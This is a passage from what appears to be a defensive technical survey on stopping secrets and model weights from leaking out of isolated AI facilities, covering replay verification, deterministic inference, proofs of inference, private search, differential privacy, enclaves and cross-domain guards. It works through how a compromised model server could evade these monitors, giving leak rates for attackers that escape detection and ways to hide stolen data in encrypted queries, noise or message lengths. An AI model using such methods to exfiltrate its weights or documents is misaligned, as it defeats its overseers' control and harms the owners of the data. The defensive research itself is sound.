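The researchers tested the method on four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum per token, which they describe as a more than 200-fold slowdown.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of less than 10⁻², or 1%, but the body gives 10⁻² per cent, or one honest token in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. If false alarms are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of containing at least one at the lower rate and more than a 99% chance at the higher rate. An operator could therefore block flagged answers automatically only at the lower rate.

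According to the body of the paper, a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days to leak, instead of about one, at "1000Gb" of traffic a day. The calculation works only if "Gb" means gigabytes rather than gigabits, which would match the 1 TB of text a day assumed elsewhere in the paper.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who can send any token, at about 17 bits each. An attacker who wants the text to look natural can hide far fewer bits in each token even without replay, so replay slows that attacker by a smaller factor. The 0.5% figure also comes from honest traffic, and a compromised server could produce suspicious tokens far more often. The limit therefore holds only if the operator also reacts to a rise in suspicious tokens.

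Random checks are better at catching long thefts than short ones. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking 460 random messages gives a 99% chance of examining at least one that does. But at roughly 0.1 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into about 2,600 tokens, or five or six answers. An operator who checks 1% of answers would miss all of them about 94% of the time. To protect a key, the operator has to check every answer before it leaves, which is more realistic for a small laboratory than for a public service.

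### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can keep each answer within the normal range of noise, so the operator has to combine evidence from many answers. But a test with even a small false-alarm rate will eventually flag an honest server if it is repeated often enough. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

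The test depends on where mismatches occur, not just whether they occur, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one. Honest mismatches are concentrated in near-ties between tokens. At the closest ties, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens differed on replay, compared with less than 0.1% where the right token led by a wide margin.

The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the total by

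1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a chosen margin and 0 if it does not. The value *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The value λ works like the size of a bet and depends only on earlier answers. For example, if *q* = 0.05 and λ = 10, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it.

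If the server is honest, the expected multiplier is at most 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the total has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor raises the alarm at 200. It allows another 0.5% for the chance that *q* was too low, so the lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. In practice, the monitor averages seven totals with different margins, so the operator doesn't have to choose a single margin.

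The guarantee requires the operator to measure the normal rate of mismatches during a period when they know the server is honest. It also assumes that the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same afterwards. A research team that moves to a new subject might change the mismatch rate enough that the operator has to measure it again.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models, using 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each setting. The seed-aware attacker knows which token the seed prescribes and deviates from it only in near-ties, while the seed-blind attacker does not know the prescribed token. The table gives the seed-aware attacker's fastest setting.

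| Model | Seed-blind leak, bits per token | Median answers before alarm | Seed-aware leak, bits per token | Seed-aware sequences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

In the tests, the monitor caught every seed-blind sequence and raised no false alarms. It missed many slower leaks by the seed-aware attacker, especially on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers contain more wide-margin mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but the tests covered only four models, too few to show that this design is the cause.

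A small secret can leak before even a quick alarm goes off. At the average answer length in the tests, the seed-blind attacker could have sent more than 256 bits, the length of an encryption key, before the median alarm on three of the four models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seed-aware attacker could have sent about 2,100 bits in 250 answers, enough for eight such keys, without setting off an alarm. These figures are theoretical, because the experiment did not measure how much a receiver recovered.

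The same experiment included the earlier three-label detector, set to raise an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. It missed every seed-blind sequence and raised an alarm on every matching honest one. The attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the detector labelled suspicious but never dangerous. Honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, and when noise changed the outcome for such a token, the detector labelled it dangerous. The result counts against this alarm rule more than against replay itself, because the original paper let each operator decide how to combine the labels.

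### Forty megabits a second

A small leak per token becomes large on a big enough system. Cankaya and colleagues start from the 0.5% result, which they round to 0.1 bits per token, and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second.

At 40 Mbit/s, 1 TB of weights takes about 2.3 days to leak. If the attacker first compresses the weights 16-fold, this falls to about three and a half hours. These are worst-case estimates because they assume the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer.

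A small isolated team is more at risk of leaking short documents than model weights. If its model sends out 1.8 million words a day, or about 2.4 million tokens, the same leak rate per token gives 240,000 bits a day. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 90,000 years to leak, but a 30-kilobyte document could leak in a day.

### Making inference exactly repeatable

An attacker could not use the near-ties to hide information if honest runs always rounded the same way. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation between runs to batching, in which a server processes many requests together. The batch size can change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. The company rewrote the main operations to use a fixed order and got 1,000 identical outputs from a small model, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts. Throughput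 fell by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

In other measurements, the loss of throughput depended on the workload. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% and proposes padding batches to standard sizes as a method with less overhead.

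The built-in deterministic modes were also incomplete. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in both SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, when conditions other than batch size varied. One condition was whether the model was reading or writing text. Replay depends on the two matching, because the server writes the answer and the verifier only reads it.

By November 2026, getting repeatable results took much less extra time. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast routines already give repeatable results, and that variation enters when the software picks a routine to suit the current batch. They fixed the choice of routines in advance. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. A training program that only read the finished answers reproduced the probability of every chosen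 token, bit for bit.

With exact replay, the verifier accepts only one answer for each prompt and seed, so *N* is 1 and the limit on the attacker's advantage falls to zero. An operator can block any answer that differs by even one token, but a compromised server could still signal by failing to answer.

Exact replay also makes it harder to keep the verifier independent, because identical results generally require the same type of processor and the same routines. A flaw in either could affect both machines. Cankaya and colleagues suggest simulating the processors in software, or replaying on identical hardware that the inspector does not trust but whose network connections are controlled.

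### Proofs instead of a trusted copy

Replay requires a trusted machine that holds the weights. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the server instead provides evidence that a particular model produced the answer, and anyone can check that evidence without the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs used to be too slow for regular use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a request of 1,024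 tokens is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as serving the same text.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. The article also reports that FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens of context and to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling.

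*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model produced a complete answer, including each random choice, from a seed that the server did not choose. This would remove an attacker's freedom to vary the text. A proof for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters costs about 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens. The model also has to run in whole-number arithmetic, and this version's top choice of token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to prove answers from ordinary serving without changing the arithmetic, but one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of processor time.

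A proof sent from an isolated system is itself outbound data. A FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB, or about 150 million bits, far more than the answer it accompanies. Zero-knowledge proofs use random numbers, and a compromised server might choose those numbers to encode a message. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights.

An operator should therefore check proofs inside the boundary and then discard them. But a trusted machine inside the boundary can usually hold the weights, so it can use replay instead, which gives similar assurance with far less computing. Proofs are more useful when the checker must not have the weights, such as when one country inspects another's data centre.

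### Secrets that the model reveals by itself

Replay and proofs show that an answer came from the right model, prompt and seed, but a verified answer may still contain a secret. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* states that its method offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. The same limit applies to any other secret the model can read.

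In the earlier example of a web page with a hidden instruction to copy secret files into a summary, the trusted copy follows the same instruction and produces the same summary, so every token matches and the summary passes the check. A careless quotation from a classified report also passes. If training taught the model to hide messages in its answers, those pass too, because the trusted copy has the same weights.

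Replay therefore protects the weights better than the documents. A model doesn't normally have access to its own weights as data, so a thief who wants them has to tamper with the server, and replay can detect that. But an answer that reveals a document's contents can be exactly what the model should have produced from its inputs, in which case replay won't detect the leak.

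## Encrypted queries and statistical privacy guarantees

Search terms and questions sent to an outside model can contain secrets, and replay verification does not detect such leaks. Cryptography can hide some of these messages from whoever receives them, and statistics can limit what a published result reveals about any one record. Both approaches offer proven guarantees, but the proofs assume that the sending software follows the rules.

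### Fetching a record without revealing which one

Private information retrieval lets a client fetch a record from a server without revealing which record it fetched. The simplest way is to download the whole collection. Other methods transfer less data by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains one such method, SimplePIR.

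Suppose a server holds four digits in a grid, and the client wants the 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 1 |

All arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. Each column has a public random number, 123 for the first and 456 for the second, and the client picks a secret number, 7. For each column, the client multiplies the public number by 7 and adds a small random error. It then adds 100 to the column it wants:

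- Column 1: 123 × 7 + 2 = 863
- Column 2: 456 × 7 − 1 + 100 = 3,291, which becomes 291

The server receives 863 and 291, which don't reveal that the client wants the second column. For each row, it multiplies the records by these numbers and adds the results. For row 1 it gets 5 × 863 + 3 × 291 = 5,188, or 188 modulo 1,000. The client also needs a "hint", the same calculation on the public numbers, which is 5 × 123 + 3 × 456 = 1,983, or 983. The hint doesn't depend on the query, so the client can download it in advance. The client multiplies the hint by 7, which gives 881 modulo 1,000, and subtracts that from 188. The result is −693, or 307 after adding 1,000. Rounded to the nearest hundred, that is 300, so the record is 3.

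The method works because the terms containing the secret cancel, leaving 3 × 100 plus a small error. Anyone could guess a secret of 7, so Wang and colleagues use a secret of 1,024 large numbers. Security depends on the assumption that no feasible computation can distinguish such noisy products from random numbers (the "learning with errors" assumption). Cryptographers have studied this assumption for two decades but have not proved it.

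The server has to process every record for every query, because skipping some would show that the client did not want them. Traffic grows more slowly than the number of records. With a million records arranged in a square grid, the client sends only 1,000 numbers and receives 1,000 back.

### Tiptoe, a private web search

A client must know where a record is to fetch it, but a search starts from a question. In *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (2023), Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues built a search engine that reduces searching to fetching. A small model turns each web page into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers, so that pages with similar meanings get similar lists. The client turns its query into a list in the same way. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how well the page matches the query, and the server can compute this score while the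 query stays encrypted.

Tiptoe groups pages on similar topics into clusters to save traffic. The client keeps a list of the cluster centres and picks the cluster nearest to its query. It then sends a long encrypted list with the query in that cluster's position and zeros everywhere else, which hides the choice of cluster from the server. The client decrypts the scores that the server returns and fetches the best pages' addresses by private information retrieval.

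Henzinger and colleagues define query privacy by comparing two secrets, as noninterference does. For any two queries, no feasible computation can distinguish the client's messages for one from its messages for the other. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls every server and deviates from the protocol.

A Tiptoe search of 360 million web pages on 45 servers took 2.7 seconds, used 56.9 MiB of traffic and cost about $0.003 in computing. Privacy adds less computation than one might expect because the server precomputes the hint. According to Liu's MIT lecture notes, *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (2026), the server then does about as many operations as it would without encryption, but on 64-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

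Tiptoe's results are worse than an ordinary search engine's. On a standard test, it ranked the best page 7.7th on average, compared with 2.3rd for a leading engine without privacy and 6.7th for a classic keyword method. Most of the loss comes from searching only one cluster, which contained the best page for only about 35% of the queries. Tiptoe also does poorly on searches for names, phone numbers and other exact strings.

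Tiptoe does not hide when or how often a client searches, and a client that then opens a result in the ordinary way reveals its interest. The servers can also return false results. For an isolated site, a local copy is simpler than private search. The $70 data diode could bring the whole 48 GiB Tiptoe index inside in about 16 minutes. Private search is more useful for collections that are too large or change too quickly to copy, or whose owners won't hand them over.

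### Private search since Tiptoe

Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, ran several methods on the same computer. On 100,000 short passages, Tiptoe's method took 190 times as long per query as plain search, and they estimate that a search of 8.8 million passages would take 46 seconds. A newer method, EMVP, is only about four times slower than plain search. It encrypts the query and the documents but reveals which clusters the client searches. A cluster often corresponds to a topic, and an intelligence agency may need to keep the topic of its searches secret.

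Wang and colleagues also hide the cluster, with much less data transfer. Their system, Amora, links similar passages in a graph and stores neighbouring ones together, so that one encrypted query returns scores for a whole group. On 8.8 million passages, a search took 1.77 seconds and used 7.45 MB of traffic. Pacmann, the previous leading system of this kind, took 1.56 seconds but used 405 MB, and its results were slightly worse. Amora also cut the initial download from 26 GB to 476 MB. Amora's test collection was about one-fortieth the size of Tiptoe's.

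Amora hides how many groups a search needs by always making the same number of requests, adding dummy requests when a search needs fewer. The proof does not cover how long the client takes between requests. Wang and colleagues say a designer can fix this by padding the client's work to a constant time.

According to Henzinger, Apple uses the private retrieval scheme SimplePIR in Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI models on servers meant to keep users' data private. A contents list of Apple's security guide, reproduced by ConductAtlas, describes using private retrieval to get data from servers outside the system's trust boundary. An isolated site would need it for the same purpose.

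### Differential privacy

Retrieval protects a question, but users also want to send out results computed from secrets, such as a count or a summary. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy, which limits how much such a result can depend on any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections that differ in a single record, and let *M* be a procedure that computes a result using some random noise. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

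Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less a record can affect the result. The term δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the main bound fails, and designers set it close to zero.

For example, suppose an isolated site wants to publish how many of its 1,000 reports mention a certain chemical. One report can change the count by at most one, so if a program adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε, the published count satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Suppose also that an attacker knows whether every report but one mentions the chemical, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the remaining one does. The table shows how certain the published count can make the attacker about that report.

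| ε | e^ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing about the report, and an error of 10 in 1,000 is tolerable. At ε = 10, the theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful.

Epsilons also add up across releases, so in the worst case 100 counts at ε = 0.1 give the same protection as one release at ε = 10. An operator therefore has to set a total budget and stop releasing results when it runs out, which suits occasional statistics better than daily queries.

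A fact that appears in many records gets much less protection. If 100 reports name the same secret site, removing the fact means changing 100 records, so the effective ε is up to 100 times larger. Suppose all 1,000 reports mention a weapons programme that outsiders do not know exists. A count of those reports with an average error of 10 would come out near 1,000, so the noise would not hide the programme. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that no single report affects the result much.

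### Writing text under differential privacy

Adding noise to a count is easy because a count is one number. For text, one approach is to add the noise during training. The trainer limits how much each example can change the model's weights and adds random noise to every update. The finished model can write any amount of text without using more of the privacy budget.

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, is the best-known example. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Google judged its quality comparable to models from about five years earlier. The guarantee treats each passage of 1,024 tokens as one record. A 5,000-word document fills about seven such passages, so the effective ε for the whole document could be 14, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 1.2 million (e¹⁴). Google cautioned that the model can still state a fact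 that appears in many passages.

Another approach protects the model's output without changing the model. In 2024, Kareem Amin and colleagues at Google generated synthetic text by giving each record to a separate run of the same model. A program limits and averages the runs' scores for the next token, so no single record can change the average much, then picks a token at random based on the averaged scores. Generating text this way uses up part of the privacy budget. The method also favours what many records have in common and suppresses details that appear in only one. This is useful for producing realistic sample data, but an analyst often wants those details.

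Differential privacy can also protect queries. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the client adds noise to its query and turns it into a short code. The server uses the code to pick a shortlist of documents, then scores only the shortlisted documents, under encryption. With a collection of 2.68 million passages, the method added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time a 32-billion-parameter model took to look up documents and write a short answer.

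The faster method has a weaker guarantee, which makes similar queries hard to tell apart but leaves queries on different topics distinguishable. One of Hua and colleagues' comparisons uses ε = 16, and e¹⁶ is almost nine million, so the formula alone guarantees little even for similar queries. They also ran attacks that try to reconstruct the query from the code, and the noise made these much less successful. This is evidence of protection only against the attacks they tried, whereas Tiptoe's proof covers every feasible attack if its assumption holds.

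### Sending secrets to a model in an enclave

Some users want a stronger outside model to read the secret material itself. The model could in principle run under homomorphic encryption, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges the technique too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed. The paper instead describes confidential computing, in which the server decrypts the data only inside an enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and its administrators.

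The client needs to know that it is talking to a real enclave running the right program. The enclave shows this by attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype on Nvidia's H100 processor that works as follows:

1. The client and the enclave agree on a fresh encryption key for the session.
2. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
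3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. The client sends its encrypted question. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, a model with 32 billion parameters ran less than 1% slower on long inputs, because it works on decrypted data.

The same mechanism can protect model weights. The operator stores them encrypted, and a key server releases the key only to an enclave with a valid attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which only a small "loader" program handles decrypted data, so most of the inference software can change without affecting confidentiality. Because some AI processors lacked full support for enclaves, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security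 and for the software that separates virtual machines.

The encryption between client and enclave has a mathematical basis, but the enclave's isolation depends on engineering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, and list ways the design could still fail. A flaw in the chip could expose its memory, or a stolen signing key could let an attacker forge attestations. An administrator who can edit the key server's rules can give themselves access to the weights. An attacker could also start an old version of the enclave that has a known flaw, if the key server still accepts that version.

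Attestation also only identifies which program is running. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a program can destroy confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption by sending all its data to another server, so someone has to review the code. Reviewing the chip is harder, and Gloria Z considers this the biggest obstacle to using enclaves between parties who do not trust each other. Biderman and colleagues trust the chip makers outright, and their prototype also required trust in Microsoft's cloud, which ran closed-source software around the enclave.

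Tools can also leak private information. Tinfoil's *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026) explains that when a model in one of the company's enclaves searches the web, it sends out search terms derived from the private conversation. The search provider can read those terms, and a court can order it to hand them over.

### Rewriting the question

A user can also try to keep secrets out of the query by having a small trusted model on the isolated side read the material and send a stronger outside model only what that model needs. In Minions, an earlier project by Biderman and colleagues, a local model shared the work on the user's data with a stronger cloud model, which cut the cost of cloud use by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality. These figures do not measure leakage. Users asked for a guarantee that no identifying data would leave their computers, and the team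 built the enclave prototype in response.

In another version, described in *PAPILLON* (Li Siyan and colleagues, 2025), a local model removed private details from real users' requests, sent the rewritten requests to a stronger model and used the replies to write the final answers. Quality stayed high for 85.5% of requests, but 7.5% of the private details still leaked.

That leak rate is an average over one set of test requests and does not bound the chance that the next request will leak. If the rate carried over to an isolated site, 100 questions with one secret name each would reveal about seven or eight names. Classified work is also likely to be harder to protect than the test requests, where leaks were counted by details such as names. A question about an unusual alloy can reveal a project even with every name removed. Rewriting therefore suits material whose exposure would be embarrassing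 but not disastrous.

### The assumption that the sender is honest

All these methods protect the sender from the receiver. Kermarrec and colleagues describe the client as "fully trusted", Hua and colleagues assume "uncompromised endpoints", and Biderman and colleagues assume that attackers cannot run code on the user's computer. These assumptions are reasonable for a person who wants privacy from a search company, but with an isolated AI system, the sender may be a compromised server with an accomplice outside.

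Encryption then helps the attacker. The compromised server can replace a Tiptoe query with a stolen file encrypted with a key that the accomplice knows. The security proof shows that nobody without the key can distinguish a query from random numbers, and the encrypted file also looks random, so a guard at the boundary cannot tell them apart. The outside search server would return a useless answer, which the attacker can ignore.

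A Tiptoe search uploads about 49 MB, so one fake query could carry the 30-kilobyte document or the encryption key many times over, and about 20,600 could carry a terabyte of weights. An ordinary 50-character search is 50 bytes, and a guard can read it.

Differential privacy has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In the example with an average error of 10, a compromised program could set the noise to make the published count end in any digit. Each count would then carry about 3.3 bits, so 78 counts could carry an encryption key, and the errors would still look like ordinary noise.

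### Taking the encryption away from the sender

The most direct remedy is to move the encryption to a small trusted machine at the boundary. The isolated model gives this machine a query in a fixed format, such as 192 numbers and a cluster number. The machine chooses the key and all the random numbers itself, encrypts the query and sends it at a set time. If no query is waiting, it sends a dummy query.

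A compromised model can then choose only the content of the query, which the accomplice cannot decrypt. If the machine keeps to its schedule regardless of what comes back, outside observers see the same kind of traffic whatever the model asks, and even if it asks nothing. The link satisfies noninterference against any attacker with feasible computing power, even though data flows both ways. The trusted computing base is the small machine, its clock and its source of random numbers. As with an inward data diode, the guarantee covers confidentiality but not integrity.

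Preparing a Tiptoe query takes the client almost 38 seconds of computing, so such a link could realistically handle one query a minute. At that rate, it would cost about $4.30 a day and send out about 70 GB of data a day, far more than an outbound cap meant to protect model weights would normally allow. An attacker who took over the small machine could send out a terabyte in about two weeks. Amora's lower traffic would reduce this risk, at least for smaller collections.

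If the isolated server has to do the encryption itself, the guard can determine the server's random choices by supplying the seed for the random numbers, along with the key. The guard then receives the query and its encrypted form, and repeats the encryption. Any difference between the two encrypted results reveals tampering, as in replay verification. The guard must supply the key because software with a built-in key would let its author decrypt every query.

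Sometimes the guard must not read the query, for example because its staff lack clearance. In 2015, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed a "cryptographic reverse firewall", which mixes fresh random numbers into each encrypted message without decrypting it. This removes anything hidden in the sender's random choices, but it works only with protocols whose messages can be changed in this way. The server could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that it encrypted the query correctly, but it might also hide data in the proof.

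Alternatively, a trusted hardware enclave inside the isolated server could hold the key, encrypt the queries, and prove to the guard by attestation that it runs the approved program. This avoids building a separate machine, but a flaw in the chip would let a compromised server forge the proof or read the key.

An outside model in an enclave needs the same protection on the sending side, which would still let some information through. Standard encryption hides the text of a message but not its length. If a compromised model can choose among 4,096 lengths, each message carries 12 bits and 22 messages carry an encryption key, so the trusted machine has to pad every message to the same size. The operator must also turn off web search and similar tools in the outside enclave, because the compromised model could leak the secret by having the outside model search for it.

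For differential privacy, the trusted program has to compute the count as well as add the noise. If it accepts a number from the compromised model and only adds noise, the model can submit 0 or 1,000 to signal one bit, and noise with an average error of 10 will not hide the difference.

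## Automated guards and complete designs for secure facilities

Governments already connect classified networks to less classified ones through systems called cross-domain solutions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, describes them in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). A cross-domain solution controls which data pass between networks with different security policies, and it must be highly trusted. It usually combines several products, such as guards, data diodes, content filters, malware scanners and logging systems. It blocks everything by default and lets through only data that match preset rules. Some cross-domain solutions carry fixed-format military messages, and others carry ordinary business files.

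### One file's path across the boundary

Suppose a researcher on the isolated side wants to send out a two-page test report that a model wrote as a word-processor document. A typical design handles it in six steps:

1. A program at the boundary receives the file, stores it and closes the connection. The network packets and their technical fields go no further.
2. A checker compares the file with a grammar, a complete set of rules for what the format may contain. A modern word-processor document is a compressed archive of smaller files. The checker rejects it if any part is unknown, out of place or too large.
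3. A rebuilding program reads the headings, paragraphs and table cells and writes them into a new, simpler file. It copies nothing else, so comments, tracked changes, macros and the author's name stay behind.
4. A filter applies rules about content. It may require a release label, limit the file's length and reject any file that contains a word from a list of secret project names.
5. The guard sends the new file over an outward diode to a program outside, which opens a fresh connection to the recipient.
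6. The system logs who sent the file, what each check found and what left.

Inbound files go through similar steps. Rebuilding is especially useful for them because the program can remove an attack without detecting it. For example, it leaves out a malicious macro because macros are not on the list of things to copy.

The rebuilding program has to read the hostile file, so it is the part an attacker is most likely to take over. Designers can add a second checker after it that accepts only the new, simpler format. That checker can be small enough to verify, and it limits what a compromised rebuilding program can pass on. ASD also warns of attacks on the supply chain and on supporting systems such as clocks, logs and user accounts. A guard should therefore fail in a controlled way, so that the loss of one component does not open the link.

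Rebuilding a file also copies any data hidden in the content it preserves. In a photograph of one million pixels, changing the lowest bit of each pixel's three colour values makes no visible difference. Those bits can hold 375 kilobytes, enough for 12 copies of the 30-kilobyte document from the earlier comparison, and a program that copies the pixels exactly will copy them too. Adding noise to the picture or shrinking it would destroy most of the hidden data but also lower the picture's quality somewhat.

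### Why a guard can check a fixed format completely

A guard has an easier task if every message follows a short grammar, such as this one for a temperature sensor:

```
message := "SENSOR" id "TEMP" value "STATUS" state
id      := 01 to 16
value   := 000 to 999
state   := OK | WARN | FAIL
```

The checker reads the message once and compares each field with its permitted values. The grammar allows 16 × 1,000 × 3 = 48,000 messages, and a designer can prove that the checker accepts exactly those. Each message carries at most log₂ 48,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

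The check covers the form of the message but not whether its contents are true. A compromised sensor could report false temperatures and leak a 256-bit encryption key in 17 messages that all pass the check. But the designer knows in advance the most that could leak, and can reduce it by rounding the temperatures or sending fewer messages.

A grammar for free text can limit the length and the characters, but it has to accept nearly every sentence. It cannot check whether the text reveals a secret, because that depends on what the words mean and what the reader already knows. ASD's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* says there are practically unlimited ways to hide data among valid data. A system that handles complex data types can therefore reduce the bandwidth of covert channels but is unlikely to remove them, and word lists alone will not stop a deliberate leak.

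ASD also cautions that approving a cross-domain solution for one use does not approve it for another. For example, a guard's ten-year record of passing sensor readings safely is no evidence of how it would handle essays written by a language model.

Software is another difficult case. A guard cannot rebuild a program from permitted parts without risking breaking it, and no checker can determine in general what a program will do, though it can confirm who signed it. Guards still save a lot of work here. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA, 2025) announced on 24 June that it had approval to use a cross-domain solution for moving data between unclassified and classified systems. Such transfers had often required staff to burn CDs and carry them by hand. The agency's software development teams benefit most because they need frequent transfers.

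### Networks that New Zealand forbids agencies to join

Some governments restrict which networks a cross-domain solution may connect at all. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), another part of New Zealand's security manual, forbids any gateway that lets data flow directly

- from a Top Secret network to any network below Secret,
- from a Secret network to an Unclassified one, or
- from a Confidential network to an Unclassified one.

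An agency that wants to link a highly classified system to the internet has to go through a less classified system approved for an internet connection. Data from a Top Secret network would have to cross a Secret network and then at least one less classified network before reaching the internet.

Each highly classified connection also needs separate inward and outward paths, each with its own diode and equipment. According to GCSB, such gateways generally carry only highly structured formal messages. "Trusted sources", people on a strictly limited list, must authorise all data that leave a classified network, and the agency must log every export. An answer from a model on the Top Secret network would therefore need at least two authorisations, one to leave that network and another to leave the Secret one.

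The chain of networks gives defenders several chances to stop an attack, particularly if each crossing uses different equipment. It helps less against a message hidden in a model's choice of words, because the message survives every crossing that preserves the text, and a filter that cannot detect it at the first crossing is unlikely to detect it at the second.

### A guard built on a verified kernel

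Governments keep the designs and test results of most cross-domain solutions secret, so outsiders cannot check them. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues object to this secrecy in *vCDS*, a paper that the US Air Force cleared for release in June 2021. They also repeat the criticism that Common Criteria assessors examine the paperwork and not the product. They propose an seL4-based architecture, which they describe as the first cross-domain solution with a formally verified trusted computing base.

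The architecture has three layers. The bottom layer is a processor with a hardware enclave, which protects the secret side's data from software and from some physical attacks on memory. The middle layer is the verified kernel. The top layer contains two separate programs, one for the secret side and one for the less secret side, and the kernel controls what passes between them.

One proposed use is a sensor that searches an unclassified network for signs of intrusion. The signs are classified, so the sensor has to compare them with the traffic without revealing them to the computer it runs on. This would let an organisation use secret information where the data is, instead of importing all the data.

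The kernel's proof covers the separation between the two programs. The architecture can also include a guard that checks whether a sentence can leave. The verified kernel makes this guard much harder to bypass, but the proof does not cover the guard's judgements about content. Daughety and colleagues follow the Bell-LaPadula rules and deliberately restrict their goal to confidentiality, so the design does not guarantee that poisoned data stays out. They also want the sensor to leak nothing through timing or power use, but the 2013 seL4 proof covers neither.

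### Traits that pass through filtered data

Isolated AI sites may want to import data written by other models, because developers often train one model on another's output. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show how little a content filter can establish about such data. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original method:

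1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts 100 times each.

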